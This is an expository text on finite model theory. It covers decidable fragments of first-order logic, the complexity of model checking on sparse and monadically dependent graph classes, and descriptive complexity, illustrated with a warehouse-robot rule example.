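The guarded fragment limits how quantifiers reach objects instead of how many variables there are. When a quantified formula has two or more free variables, a single atom, the guard, must contain all of them. In symbols, quantifiers take the form ∀x̄ (γ → ψ) or ∃x̄ (γ ∧ ψ), where the atom γ contains every free variable of ψ. (The fragment allows unguarded quantifiers in front of formulas with at most one free variable.) In the exit rule At(x, y) is a guard. Guards can have more than two arguments, as in this carrying rule, where Carries(r, x, y) means that robot r is carrying item x to place y:

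∀r ∀x ∀y (Carries(r, x, y) → ¬At(x, y))

The guarded fragment cannot express rules about objects that share no atom. "Every fragile item is kept apart from every heavy item", or ∀x ∀y ((Fragile(x) ∧ Heavy(y)) → Apart(x, y)), is an FO² sentence but not a guarded one. The one-place rule is not guarded either, because no atom contains its x, y and z. Kieroński, Rudolph and Šimkus (2026) point out that adding such "at most one" constraints to the guarded fragment makes it undecidable.

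When the guarded fragment is restricted to two variables, counting quantifiers can be added and finite satisfiability remains decidable. *Complexity of the Guarded Two-Variable Fragment with Counting Quantifiers* puts the problem for this combination in EXPTIME. Adding a single constant, such as dock, makes it NEXPTIME-complete, according to *Data-Complexity of the Two-Variable Fragment with Counting Quantifiers* (2008).

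The full guarded fragment has the finite model property, with models of at most doubly exponential size. Satisfiability is complete for 2EXPTIME, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in about 2^(2^(nᵏ)) steps, where n is the input length and k is a constant. The complexity falls to EXPTIME when the number of arguments per relation has a fixed limit.

One can sometimes add a missing guard to a rule. *The Guarded Fragment with Nested Equivalences* (Fiuk, 2026) gives the example of an access policy which says that if a user has access to a document, some administrator manages the document and has granted the user permission. No atom in this rule contains the user, the document and the administrator together, so Fiuk adds a new one, Guard(u, d, a), to the existential part. This doesn't affect whether the rules are satisfiable, because one can always choose Guard to hold wherever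 it needs to. Adding a new guard to a ∀ doesn't work, because the formula would no longer constrain combinations of objects for which the guard is false.

The triguarded fragment, which Kieroński and colleagues define, requires a guard only when the quantified formula has three or more free variables. It therefore contains both FO² and the guarded fragment, as long as equality signs never connect two different variables. It also contains rules that belong to neither, such as this one, where Route(z, x, y) means that z is a route from x to y:

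∀x ∀y ((Place(x) ∧ Place(y)) → ∃z Route(z, x, y))

Kieroński and colleagues prove that the triguarded fragment has the finite model property, again with models of at most doubly exponential size. Satisfiability is complete for 2NEXPTIME, where checking a proposed solution may take doubly exponential time. If the number of arguments per predicate is bounded, it is NEXPTIME-complete, as for FO². If the rules are also fixed and only the list of recorded facts grows, it is NP-complete. This last case applies, for example, to a warehouse operator who keeps the same rules and updates the stock record every hour.

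### Fluted sentences

W.V. Quine introduced the fluted fragment, which restricts the order of variables in atoms. Quantifiers introduce the variables in the order x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, and the arguments of every atom must be consecutive variables, in order, ending with the most recent one. Once a quantifier has introduced x₃, atoms can have the form P(x₃), Link(x₂, x₃) or Carries(x₁, x₂, x₃). The exit rule is fluted: ∀x₁ ∀x₂ (At(x₁, x₂) → ∃x₃ Link(x₂, x₃)).

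Pratt-Hartmann, Szwast and Tendera (2018), in *Quine's Fluted Fragment Revisited*, note that fluted formulas arise naturally as translations of English sentences like "no lecturer introduces any professor to every student". A warehouse version is "no robot takes any fragile item to every dock". The fluted fragment does not require guards or limit the number of variables.

Fluted sentences cannot express the two-way rule, because Link(x₂, x₁) reverses the order of the variables. *Interpolation in First-Order Logic* (ten Cate and Comer, 2025) gives two structures that satisfy the same fluted sentences. The first is two points with links in both directions, and the second is an endless line of points, each with a link to the next. The two-way rule holds only in the first.

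The fluted fragment has the finite model property, but some of its satisfiable formulas have only very large models. Pratt-Hartmann and colleagues construct such formulas by layering counters. With n unary labels, objects can represent numbers below 2ⁿ. These objects then serve as digit positions for a second layer of objects, whose links to them encode numbers with 2ⁿ binary digits. Every two extra variables allow another layer. With five labels, formulas with four variables can force at least 2³² objects, about 4 billion, and formulas with six variables can force a number of objects that takes over a billion decimal digits to write down. Satisfiability is Tower-complete, which means that the running time is a tower of exponentials whose height grows with the input. With at most three variables, though, it is in NEXPTIME.

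These counters refute William Purdy's published proof that fluted sentences have exponential-sized models. *Preservation and Definability for the Fluted Fragment* (Ding, 2026) refutes another of Purdy's claims. It also gives a fluted sentence that completely determines a relation from a unary label, although no fluted formula defines the relation from that label. An author who introduces a helper relation may therefore be unable to eliminate it within the fragment.

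*On Homogeneous Models of Fluted Languages* (Kojelis, 2024) adds periodic counting to the fluted fragment, which allows rules such as "every pallet holds an even number of crates". Finite satisfiability remains Tower-complete. Counting makes the problem undecidable in the adjacent fragment, a more permissive relative in which the variables in an atom may also step backwards.

| Fragment | A rule it can express | A rule it cannot express | Size of smallest finite model, at most | Finite satisfiability |
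|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exists-forall (EPR) | Nothing is in two places | Every fragile object is somewhere | Constants plus existential quantifiers | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Two variables (FO²) | Fragile and heavy items are kept apart | Nothing is in two places | Exponential | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Two variables with counting (C²) | Nothing is in two places | What is inside a crate is inside its container | Doubly exponential | NEXPTIME-complete |
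| Guarded | No robot carries an item to where it already is | Fragile and heavy items are kept apart | Doubly exponential | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Triguarded | Any two places have a route between them | Nothing is in two places | Doubly exponential | 2NEXPTIME-complete |
| Fluted | Every place that holds something has a way out | Every link runs both ways | Tower of exponentials | Tower-complete |

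The tracking, one-place and exit rules can all be written in C², so it is a sensible starting point for the warehouse. Its main weakness is that a sentence can't involve three objects at once unless it can reuse a variable.

### Where decidability breaks

Finite satisfiability becomes undecidable with a third variable, even with a single binary relation and no equality sign, as noted in the previous section. The rule about crates and containers is a natural example that needs three variables: if x is inside y and y is inside z, then x is inside z. This rule makes Inside a transitive relation.

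Researchers have therefore studied two-variable logic in which certain relations are stipulated to be transitive. *The Finite Satisfiability Problem for Two-Variable, First-Order Logic with one Transitive Relation* (Pratt-Hartmann, 2017) proves that finite satisfiability for FO² with one such relation is decidable, in 3NEXPTIME. With two such relations, it is undecidable. This also explains the entry for C² in the table, because if a C² sentence could express transitivity, FO² with two transitive relations would be decidable. An author can therefore declare Inside transitive, but adding a second transitive relation, such as "upstream of", loses decidability. In EPR, by contrast, transitivity is an ordinary rule and any number of relations can have it.

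For FO² with one transitive relation, satisfiability has been harder to settle when infinite structures are allowed. A 2013 conference paper claimed that the problem was decidable, but *On the Satisfiability Problem for Fragments of Two-Variable Logic* (2018) withdrew the claim and left the question open. Transitive relations cause slightly less difficulty in the fluted fragment. Pratt-Hartmann and Tendera (2020) find in *The Fluted Fragment with Transitive Relations* that it keeps the finite model property with one transitive relation and becomes undecidable with three, or with two if equality is available.

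Three linear orders also make finite satisfiability undecidable for FO². The problem remains decidable if the rules mention only which object comes next in each order, rather than which comes later. Jeż, Michaliszyn and Witkowski (2026), in *Finite Satisfiability of Two-Variable Logic with Arbitrarily Many Successors*, allow any number of these "next" relations, each of which must trace a single path through the whole domain. Their proof counts the ways of joining local descriptions of the objects, with plus and minus signs chosen so that every arrangement containing a cycle cancels out. The total for a given size is positive exactly when a model of that size exists. It follows that every finitely satisfiable formula has a model of at most triply exponential size, and that an algorithm can decide finite satisfiability using doubly exponential memory. If each robot inspects every object in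 a fixed sequence, an author can require that no two robots make the same move from one object to the next, however many robots there are, but cannot write a rule about everything a robot inspects later.

Equivalence relations, such as "in the same aisle as", are transitive too. Fiuk adds them to the guarded fragment without equality and shows that the finite model property still holds if they are nested, as when objects in the same bay are always in the same aisle, and objects in the same aisle are always in the same hall. Each level can add another exponential to the size of the smallest model. Two equivalences that are not nested, such as "in the same aisle as" and "from the same supplier as", make finite satisfiability undecidable. FO², by contrast, remains decidable with two independent equivalences and becomes undecidable with three.

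A different compromise allows special relations only as guards. In *Guarded Fragments Meet Dynamic Logic*, Bednarczyk and Kieroński (2025) let a guard be a pattern of links, including "y is reachable from x by a chain of links". A rule could then require that every place reachable from a charging point has lighting. Satisfiability stays 2EXPTIME-complete, as for the plain guarded fragment, but the logic excludes equality and constants, and its rules cannot conclude that two given places are linked. The result covers satisfiability in arbitrary structures only, so a counterexample may be infinite. For guards that are merely transitive, Jeż and colleagues cite a result that finite satisfiability is 2EXPTIME-complete.

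Unrestricted equality makes finite satisfiability undecidable for the triguarded fragment, because the fragment can then express Gödel's class with equality, for which the problem is already undecidable. This class includes all sentences of the form ∀x ∀y ∃z ψ, where ψ has no quantifiers. The triguarded fragment doesn't require a guard for x and y, and a new predicate can serve as the guard for z. An author who wants to state that there is a route between any two places therefore has to leave out the rule that nothing is in two places at once, or write it for one named place at a time, as in "nothing at the dock is also on the shelf."

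## The cost of checking a sentence in one given structure

An operator with one warehouse and a complete stock record can always check whether a rule holds there. How long that takes depends on the form of the rule, the number of objects and how the recorded facts connect them.

### The recursive algorithm

The standard procedure follows the structure of the sentence. It takes a formula and an assignment of objects to the formula's free variables.

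- For an atom such as At(x, y), it looks the fact up in the record.
- For ¬ψ, it evaluates ψ and reverses the answer.
- For ψ ∧ χ, ψ ∨ χ or ψ → χ, it evaluates both parts and combines the answers.
- For ∀x ψ or ∃x ψ, it evaluates ψ once for each object as x. A ∀ needs every run to come out true, and an ∃ needs at least one.

*Logic and Computation through the Lens of Semirings* (2025) analyses this recursion for a generalisation of first-order logic, counting two calls for every "and" or "or" and one call per object for every quantifier. Multiplying these counts gives the earlier bound of about n^q for q nested quantifiers and n objects. The exit rule, ∀x ∀y (At(x, y) → ∃z Link(y, z)), has three nested quantifiers, so a million objects can require 10¹⁸ steps, which would take about 32 years at a billion steps a second. The procedure needs very little memory because it stores only its place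 in the sentence and the current object for each variable, and 20 bits are enough to identify one of a million objects.

There is a faster way to check the exit rule. One pass through the list of links can mark every place that has a way out, and one pass through the At facts can then check whether every place in use is marked. With a few million facts, this takes seconds. Database systems look for shortcuts of this kind, and first-order logic is the core of their query language, SQL (Siebertz and Vigny, 2024, *Advances in Algorithmic Meta Theorems*). The theory of model checking studies which sentences and which structures allow such shortcuts.

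### Why the problem is both easy and hard

Data complexity measures how the resources needed to check a fixed sentence grow with the structure. For first-order logic it is very low: the problem is in AC⁰, the class of problems solvable by circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size whose gates can take any number of inputs. The circuit for a sentence has an "and" gate in place of each ∀ and an "or" gate in place of each ∃, with one input per object. Its depth depends only on the sentence, so in principle it gives an answer in constant time however large the warehouse is. But for the exit rule and a million objects, this direct circuit has about 10¹⁸ gates. Real hardware has to divide that work among fewer processors, though 10,000 of them would cut the 32 years to a little over a day.

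Combined complexity counts the sentence as input too, which makes the problem PSPACE-complete. *Model-Checking on Ordered Structures* (2018) notes that this is true even for a fixed structure with two objects. To see why, suppose exactly one of the two objects is fragile. Then Fragile(x) is true for one choice of x and false for the other, so each variable acts as a switch. A sentence that begins ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃ can therefore express any statement of the form "for every setting of the first switch there is a setting of the second such that, for every setting of the third, …". Deciding such statements, with any number of switches, is the standard PSPACE-complete problem.

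Both results concern n^q, where n is the number of objects and q is the number of nested quantifiers. Data complexity holds q fixed while n grows, so n^q is polynomial in n. If q can grow, n^q grows exponentially, even when n is 2. Sixty nested quantifiers over two objects produce about as many combinations as three over a million. Data complexity is usually the better guide, because rules that people write by hand are short and stock records are long. This no longer holds when a program generates the sentences and they grow with the task.

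### Reusing variables

Some long sentences are cheap to check. Suppose the operator requires a route of exactly three links to the dock from every place that holds something:

∀x ∀y (At(x, y) → ∃z ∃u (Link(y, z) ∧ Link(z, u) ∧ Link(u, dock)))

Four nested quantifiers over a million objects give 10²⁴ combinations. But the sentence can reuse x and y, as in FO², once it no longer needs their old values:

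∀x ∀y (At(x, y) → ∃x (Link(y, x) ∧ ∃y (Link(x, y) ∧ Link(y, dock))))

This version has only two variables, but its quantifiers still nest four deep, so the recursive algorithm is no faster. Evaluating the sentence from the inside out and storing the results does save time. The first pass through the list of links finds the places that link to the dock, the second finds the places that link to one of those, and the third goes one link further back. The verifier then checks that every place in the At facts belongs to the last set.

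For sentences with at most s variables, bottom-up evaluation takes time proportional to the length of the sentence times the structure's size to the power s, so the combined complexity is polynomial for any fixed s. Chen, Elberfeld and Müller (2017), in *The parameterized space complexity of model-checking bounded variable first-order logic*, credit this observation to Moshe Vardi in 1995. A sentence describing a route of 20 links needs 21 variables if each point on the route has its own variable, and the recursive algorithm could have to check 10¹²⁶ combinations. If the sentence reuses two variables instead, bottom-up evaluation can check it in 20 passes through the list of links.

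Bottom-up evaluation needs more memory. A table of all pairs of a million objects has 10¹² entries, or 125 gigabytes at one bit each, and a table of all triples has a million times as many. Some sentences also can't be rewritten with fewer variables. For example, "There are k places, every two of which have a direct link" needs k variables.

### Fixed-parameter tractability

Now suppose the operator wants to know whether k charging points are enough for every other place to have a direct link to one of them:

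∃x₁ … ∃xₖ ∀y (y = x₁ ∨ Link(y, x₁) ∨ … ∨ y = xₖ ∨ Link(y, xₖ))

For five charging points, the recursive algorithm takes about n⁶ steps, so doubling the number of objects multiplies the time by about 64. A fixed-parameter tractable algorithm takes at most f(φ) · nᶜ steps, where f(φ) depends only on the sentence and the exponent c is the same for every sentence. If c is 1, doubling the number of objects doubles this bound, no matter how many charging points the sentence mentions.

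A fixed-parameter tractable algorithm for checking first-order sentences in all structures is unlikely to exist. First-order model checking is complete for the class AW[*], so such an algorithm exists for all graphs exactly when AW[*] equals FPT, the class of fixed-parameter tractable problems. The standard assumption that the two classes differ is unproved, and a proof would also show that P differs from PSPACE. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 does not disprove this assumption, but it removes the support for a sharper bound, under which the exponent of n must grow in proportion to the length of the sentence. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) points out that consequences of a false hypothesis may still be true.

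Conjunctive queries are a common kind of sentence that says only that there are objects related in certain ways, without "not", "or" or ∀. Limiting the number of variables is the only restriction on their form that makes them easier to check. Chen and colleagues report that, under a similar assumption and with a limit on the number of arguments per relation, a set of conjunctive queries is fixed-parameter tractable exactly when some fixed number of variables is enough to rewrite every query in the set.

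### Sparse structures

A verifier who cannot restrict the sentences can look for restrictions on the structure. Most of the results concern graphs, so the first step is to turn the structure into a graph. Its Gaifman graph joins two objects by an edge if some fact contains both (Mählmann, Ossona de Mendez and colleagues, 2026, *A Logic for Minor-Free Graph Classes*). For the warehouse, this is the floor plan with every item attached to its place.

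Detlef Seese showed in 1996 that checking takes linear time if no object has more than a fixed number of neighbours, because the truth of a first-order sentence depends only on small neighbourhoods and how often each kind occurs. If no place links to more than three others, a neighbourhood that extends two links from a place contains at most ten places, including the place itself. Such a neighbourhood can take only finitely many forms. An algorithm can classify every place by the form of its neighbourhood and count the places of each kind up to a fixed limit. For a large enough radius and limit, these counts determine whether the sentence is true. This works for the floor plan but not for the stock, because a shelf with 10,000 items has 10,000 neighbours.

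Bruno Courcelle's theorem of 1990 allows such shelves. It applies to graphs of bounded treewidth, which measures how far a graph is from being a tree. To define treewidth, we cover the graph with overlapping groups of objects, called bags, and arrange the bags in a tree so that every edge lies inside some bag and the bags containing any given object form a connected part of the tree. The treewidth is one less than the size of the largest bag, in the arrangement that keeps that size smallest. A tree has treewidth 1, and a square grid of 100 by 100 places has treewidth 100. Courcelle's algorithm works from the leaves of the tree of bags to its root. At each bag it records which formulas, up to the depth that the sentence requires, are true of the bag's objects in the part of the graph below. It computes each record from those of the bags directly underneath, so the total time is linear in the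 size of the graph. The theorem also covers monadic second-order logic, in which sentences can quantify over sets of objects. An item at a single place needs only a bag of two, so adding stock does not increase a floor plan's treewidth unless the plan has no links.

A large grid is sparse despite its high treewidth. Martin Grohe, Stephan Kreutzer and Sebastian Siebertz found the general condition under which checking is fast on sparse graphs. A class of graphs is nowhere dense if, for every length r, there is a number m such that no graph in the class contains m hubs with a separate path of at most r links between every two of them. Planar graphs (those that can be drawn without crossings), graphs of bounded treewidth and graphs with a bounded number of neighbours per object all satisfy this condition. For any ε > 0, checking a sentence on a nowhere dense class takes time n^(1+ε) times a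 factor that depends on the sentence. If deleting objects or links from a graph in a class always gives another graph in the class, nowhere density is also necessary for fixed-parameter tractability, assuming FPT ≠ AW[*].

### The boundary for hereditary classes

Some dense graphs are easy too. If every two places have a direct link, there are about n²/2 links, but all places are alike and checking is trivial. To cover such cases, researchers turned to hereditary classes, which only have to be closed under deleting objects. The relevant condition comes from Saharon Shelah's work in classical model theory and depends on whether graphs in the class can encode all others. The encoding has three steps:

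1. Take a graph from the class and colour its objects, using a fixed number of colours.
2. Replace the links, joining x and y whenever φ(x, y) or φ(y, x) is true, for a fixed first-order formula φ.
3. Delete any unwanted objects.

A class is monadically independent if a single formula and a single number of colours produce every finite graph in this way, and monadically dependent otherwise. One monadically independent class consists of layouts in which every two hubs have their own corridor, with one stopping point halfway along. We can produce any graph on the hubs by colouring a stopping point red whenever the graph links the two hubs on either side of it, and letting φ(x, y) mean "x and y both link to the same red stopping point". The class of graphs in which everything links to everything is monadically dependent. Objects of the same colour remain indistinguishable in these graphs, so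 whether two objects end up linked depends only on their colours.

*Flip-Breakability* (Dreier, Mählmann and Toruńczyk, 2024) proved that first-order model checking is AW[*]-hard on every hereditary class that is monadically independent. *First-Order Model Checking on Monadically Dependent Graph Classes*, by the same authors (November 2026), proved that on every monadically dependent class, a single algorithm checks any first-order sentence in time n^(3+ε), times a factor that depends on the class, the sentence and ε. Together, the results show that a hereditary class has fixed-parameter tractable model checking if it is monadically dependent and, assuming FPT ≠ AW[*], only if it is.

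The algorithm rebuilds the graph in stages, starting with every object in its own group and every pair undecided. Each stage either merges two groups or settles all the undecided pairs between two groups, as links or as non-links. *Monadically Dependent Graph Classes Have Almost Bounded Merge-Width* (Dreier, Mählmann and colleagues, 2026) shows how to find a suitable sequence of stages in nearly cubic time. Throughout, the algorithm keeps a description of each object's surroundings that lists which formulas are true there. The number of possible descriptions is enormous, but few of them occur in a monadically dependent class, and the algorithm stores only those.

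The three authors formalised all the results of their November paper in Lean, a program that checks proofs. GPT-6 found a gap in an earlier draft while helping to check the argument.

### What the theorem buys a verifier

The algorithm takes only a graph and a sentence as input and gives the right answer for every graph. A verifier can therefore run it without first proving that the warehouse belongs to a suitable class, because class membership affects only the running time. The result extends to structures with several binary relations, such as At and Link. Extending it to relations with three arguments, such as the carrying rule's Carries(r, x, y), remains future work.

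For a million objects, n³ is 10¹⁸, the same as for the recursive algorithm on the exit rule, so the theorem gives no improvement for sentences with three nested quantifiers. With six, it replaces 10³⁶ with 10¹⁸ multiplied by the hidden factor. Only the algorithms for sparse structures reduce the exponent of n to nearly 1.

| Class of structures | Example | Growth with n | Known bound on the hidden factor |
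|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded number of neighbours | Floor plan without stock | n | Triply exponential |
| Bounded treewidth | Branching aisles with their stock | n | Tower of exponentials |
| Nowhere dense | Floor plan without crossings, with its stock | n^(1+ε) | Tower of exponentials |
| Monadically dependent | All of these, and places that all link to each other | n^(3+ε) | Possibly not computable |

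*Elementary first-order model checking for sparse graphs* (Gajarský, Pilipczuk and colleagues, 2024) describes the constants hidden in Courcelle's theorem as "often astronomical". A triply exponential factor such as 2^(2^(2^k)) is already about 10⁷⁷ for k = 3, and a tower of five 2s has 19,729 digits. Unless FPT = AW[*], better algorithms cannot remove the towers in general, because every fixed-parameter tractable algorithm for trees needs a factor that outgrows every tower of fixed height. These are worst cases over all sentences, and a particular rule may need a far smaller factor.

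For monadically dependent classes, Dreier and colleagues do not require the factor to be computable. Their theorem guarantees that for each sentence some constant works for the whole class, but it may give no way to calculate that constant. A verifier who needs an answer by a deadline would have to rely on the recursive algorithm, whose n^q bound is known.

The theorem also provides little information about a single warehouse. Any finite graph belongs to a monadically dependent class, for instance the class containing only that graph and its parts, and on a finite class the hidden factor can account for all of the running time. The classification describes how running time grows across a family of structures of unbounded size, so it matters most to a manufacturer who will check the same rules in many warehouses.

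### Maps, databases and organisation charts

Maps are the most favourable of the three. A single-level floor plan without bridges is planar. One with lifts or overhead conveyors may not be, but each place still has few direct links. Both kinds of map remain nowhere dense when each item is attached to one place, so near-linear algorithms exist.

Databases as a whole have no such guarantee. For example, checking sentences in tables of shipments, each with one sender and one receiver, is as hard as checking them in all graphs, even though such tables look sparse, with only two facts per shipment. The shipments work like the stopping points in the corridor example, and one can turn any graph into a shipments table by adding a shipment for each link. Counting facts is therefore a poor test of whether a database is easy to check.

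Dates cause the same problem. Suppose every item has a delivery date and an expiry date, and rules can compare dates of the same kind. On a chart with delivery dates along one axis and expiry dates up the other, a diagonal row of marker items divides the space into rows and columns. Whether a cell contains an item can then record whether two markers are linked, so two independent orderings are enough to encode every graph. Individual rules may still be easy to check. For example, one can test whether items delivered earlier also expire earlier by sorting the list.

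An organisation chart is a tree, since everyone except the head has one manager, and it usually has few levels. For trees of limited depth, Gajarský and colleagues cite an algorithm whose hidden factor stays below a tower of exponentials of fixed height. They extend this to every class of graphs that excludes some fixed tree and all versions of it with edges stretched into longer paths. Rules about who is above whom add no difficulty, because with at most ten levels a formula can list all the possible chains of command. This advantage is easily lost if the company also assigns some employees to two-person projects. Call two managers connected if someone who reports to one shares a project with someone who reports to the other. The managers can then be connected in any pattern, so a three-level chart with a list of pairs can encode any graph.

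## Descriptive complexity: what a specification language can say and what it costs

Descriptive complexity is the branch of finite model theory that matches logics with complexity classes. A verifier can use it to determine which requirements a specification language can express and how much computation checking the hardest of them may take.

Consider the requirement "the robot can always reach an exit", meaning that a chain of links leads from every place to one marked Exit. First-order logic can express it with a limit on the length of the chain. For a limit of one link, the sentence is:

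∀x (Exit(x) ∨ ∃y (Link(x, y) ∧ Exit(y)))

Similar sentences cover two links, three links and so on, but no first-order sentence expresses the requirement without a limit.

### One loop or two

To prove this, compare two warehouses with 2m places each. In warehouse A, the places form a single one-way loop, and one of them is an exit. In warehouse B, they form two separate one-way loops of m places each, and the only exit is on the first loop. Warehouse A meets the requirement, but warehouse B does not, because a robot on the second loop can never reach the exit.

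An Ehrenfeucht–Fraïssé game tests whether a sentence with at most q nested quantifiers can tell two structures apart. Two players, Spoiler and Duplicator, play q rounds. In each round, Spoiler picks an object in either structure and Duplicator answers with an object in the other. Duplicator wins if, after the last round, the objects picked in one structure have the same equalities, links and exits as their partners in the other.

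If Duplicator can always win, every sentence with at most q nested quantifiers has the same truth value in both structures. Suppose instead that some such sentence were true in one structure and false in the other. Spoiler could then win by following its quantifiers, picking a witness for each ∃ in the structure where the formula is true and a counterexample for each ∀ in the structure where it is false. Whatever Duplicator picked in reply, the remaining formula would still be true in one structure and false in the other. Once no quantifiers were left, some atomic formula would differ between the two, and Duplicator would lose.

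Duplicator wins on the loops by preserving short distances. The two exits count as a pair that the players have already picked, and distance is the number of links forward from one place to another. After each move, with k rounds left, Duplicator keeps every distance between picked places either the same in both warehouses or greater than 2ᵏ in both.

- If Spoiler picks a place within 2ᵏ links of an earlier pick, ahead or behind, Duplicator copies the offset.
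- Otherwise, Duplicator picks any place that is more than 2ᵏ links from all earlier picks in both directions.

Copying an offset could fail only if the new place is also close to another earlier pick. In that case, the two earlier picks are at most 2 · 2ᵏ links apart, and Duplicator has already matched distances up to that limit. When no rounds are left, the limit is 1, so all equalities and links agree. Loops of 2^(q+1) places are long enough for this strategy. A sentence with three nested quantifiers therefore can't distinguish one loop of 32 places from two loops of 16, and any other first-order sentence fails in the same way when the loops are long enough.

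Locality, which Seese's algorithm in the previous section relies on, gives the same result without a game. Let r be the radius of the neighbourhoods that matter to a given sentence. If m is greater than 2r + 1, each warehouse has exactly one place at every position from r links before the exit to r links after it. Every other place has a plain stretch of one-way aisle as its neighbourhood. Each kind of neighbourhood occurs equally often in both warehouses, so the sentence has the same truth value in both.

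A limit on the number of places changes this. Let D₀(x, y) be x = y ∨ Link(x, y), and let Dₖ₊₁(x, y) be ∃z (Dₖ(x, z) ∧ Dₖ(z, y)). Then D₂₀(x, y) is true exactly when a chain of at most 1,048,576 links leads from x to y, and it needs only 20 nested quantifiers. A verifier could use D₂₀ for a warehouse with a million places. However, the formula contains about a million copies of D₀ when written out in full, and larger warehouses need a longer formula.

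### Defining a relation by repetition

Fixed-point logic adds an operator that defines a relation by applying a rule repeatedly. For the exits, the rule is that x belongs to the relation Out if:

Exit(x) ∨ ∃y (Link(x, y) ∧ Out(y))

Out starts empty. The first application of the rule adds the exits, the second adds every place with a link to an exit, and so on until nothing changes. With n places, at most n rounds add anything. The result is the least fixed point of the rule, and the requirement is ∀x Out(x). In warehouse B, Out ends up containing every place in the first loop and no others.

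*Descriptive Complexity in Lean* (Senellart and Gnatenko, 2026) defines three versions of the fixed-point operator. The least fixed point requires the new relation to occur only positively in the rule, so that adding objects to it never removes others. The inflationary fixed point allows negation and keeps everything added in earlier rounds. The partial fixed point replaces the whole relation in each round, so objects can drop out. If the relation never stops changing, the result is the empty relation.

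Fixed points can also express requirements about an opponent. Suppose that at some junctions, marked Dispatch, a human dispatcher decides where the robot goes next. The robot is sure to reach an exit from every place in the least relation Sure that satisfies this rule:

- x is an exit, or
- x is not a Dispatch junction and some link from x leads to a place in Sure, or
- x is a Dispatch junction with at least one outgoing link, and all its links lead to places in Sure.

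This problem is P-complete. Places where the robot chooses act as the "or" gates of a circuit and Dispatch junctions act as the "and" gates, so checking the requirement amounts to evaluating the circuit.

### Three capture theorems

A logic captures a complexity class if it expresses exactly the properties of finite structures that are decidable within that class. Ronald Fagin proved the first such theorem, for NP and existential second-order logic. Sentences in this logic start with "there are relations such that", and the rest is first-order. Suppose Clash(x, y) means that items x and y must not share a storage bay. The requirement that three bays are enough becomes:

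∃A ∃B ∃C (∀x (A(x) ∨ B(x) ∨ C(x)) ∧ ∀x ∀y (Clash(x, y) → ¬(A(x) ∧ A(y)) ∧ ¬(B(x) ∧ B(y)) ∧ ¬(C(x) ∧ C(y))))

This is the problem of colouring a graph with three colours, which is NP-complete.

One half of Fagin's theorem is easy, because the relations that the sentence requires to exist are the proposed solution, and an algorithm can check the first-order part in polynomial time. The other half uses the grid from the proof of Trakhtenbrot's theorem. If a machine checks proposed solutions for a structure with n objects in nᵏ steps, k-tuples of objects can serve as the times and cells of its run. The sentence is true when there are a linear order on the objects and relations that fill in such a grid, with the given structure in the first row and an accepting state in the last. The given structure limits the grid to polynomial size, whereas in Trakhtenbrot's proof the grid was the whole structure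 and could have any size. Senellart and Gnatenko formalised an argument of this kind in a 212,000-line library for the proof checker Lean.

With two bays the requirement is much simpler, and Senellart and Gnatenko give it as an example:

∃X ∀x ∀y (Clash(x, y) → (X(x) ↔ ¬X(y)))

For each clashing pair, this requires X to contain at least one of the two items and at most one of them. Each condition mentions X only twice. An algorithm can check a sentence in polynomial time if every condition in it mentions the guessed relations at most twice. The three-bay sentence doesn't qualify, because "every item is in A, B or C" has three mentions. A verifier can therefore write easy requirements in a language that can also express hard ones, and they will remain easy to check if the tool recognises them.

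The Immerman–Vardi theorem says that fixed-point logic captures P on ordered structures, where a relation arranges all the objects in a line. Checking a fixed-point sentence takes polynomial time because a relation with r arguments can grow at most nʳ times, and each round evaluates a fixed first-order formula. For the converse, the order turns k-tuples of objects into the numbers from 0 to nᵏ − 1, which again label the times and cells of a grid. The machine is now deterministic, so each row determines the next, and a fixed point can compute the grid row by row instead of guessing it.

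First-order logic with partial fixed points captures PSPACE, again on ordered structures. Suppose the robot rearranges the stock every night by a fixed first-order rule that computes the new At relation from the current one, and the operator wants to know whether the stock ever settles. There are 2^(n²) possible At relations, so settling may take exponentially many nights. An algorithm can simulate the process in polynomial memory because it stores only the current arrangement and a counter, which it uses to stop once some arrangement must have recurred. Conversely, a relation can hold the tape of a machine that uses polynomial memory, and each iteration replaces it with the tape after the machine's next step.

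The table also includes transitive closure, a weaker operator that expresses only "a chain of links leads from x to y". On ordered structures it captures NL, the class of problems that a nondeterministic machine can solve with only enough memory to store a fixed number of positions in the input. NL is contained in P.

| Specification language | Requirement | Worst case for a fixed sentence | Captures the class |
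|---|---|---|---|
| First-order logic | An exit is always within three links | AC⁰ | No |
| With transitive closure | The robot can always reach an exit | NL | On ordered structures |
| With least fixed points | It can do so whatever the dispatcher decides | P | On ordered structures |
| Existential second-order logic | Three bays are enough for the stock | NP | On all structures |
| With partial fixed points | The nightly rearranging eventually stops | PSPACE | On ordered structures |

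The choice of specification language determines the worst-case data complexity that the checking tool has to handle. A tool for fixed-point logic can check every fixed requirement written in that logic in polynomial time, but a tool for existential second-order logic can do this only if P = NP.

### Why order matters

A computer always receives its input in some order, but the objects in a structure need not have one. Bruse and Lange (2026), in *A Bisimulation-Invariance-Based Approach to the Separation of Polynomial Complexity Classes*, call this the order problem and explain that it disappears from NP upwards because existential second-order logic can assert that an order exists. Fixed-point logic can't do this, and without an order it can't express a very easy requirement, that the number of crates at the dock is even.

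Suppose the structure consists of n crates and no relations, and take a fixed-point sentence with k variables, where k is at most n. Exchanging any two crates changes nothing, so whether a tuple belongs to a stage of a fixed point can depend only on which of its entries are equal. The possible patterns of equality are the same for n crates as for n + 1, so the stages proceed identically and the sentence has the same truth value for both. Since one of these numbers is even and the other is odd, the sentence cannot express that the number of crates is even.

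The requirement is easy to express if the crates are ordered. Let Odd contain the first crate and every crate two places after a member of Odd. The number of crates is even exactly when the last one is not in Odd. The answer is the same for every order.

Senellart and Gnatenko's library contains a proof, using a version of the Ehrenfeucht–Fraïssé game, that fixed-point logic without an order does not capture P. It also contains a proof that adding transitive closure makes first-order logic strictly more expressive on ordered structures, because first-order logic alone cannot express evenness there, but with transitive closure it can. Neither result depends on an unproved assumption such as P ≠ NP.

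Real stock records usually have an order, because every item has a number or at least a position in memory. A verifier can use this order, but then has to make sure that the requirement doesn't depend on the numbering. For example, "The item with the lowest number is fragile" may become false when the operator renumbers the stock, even though the items themselves haven't changed.

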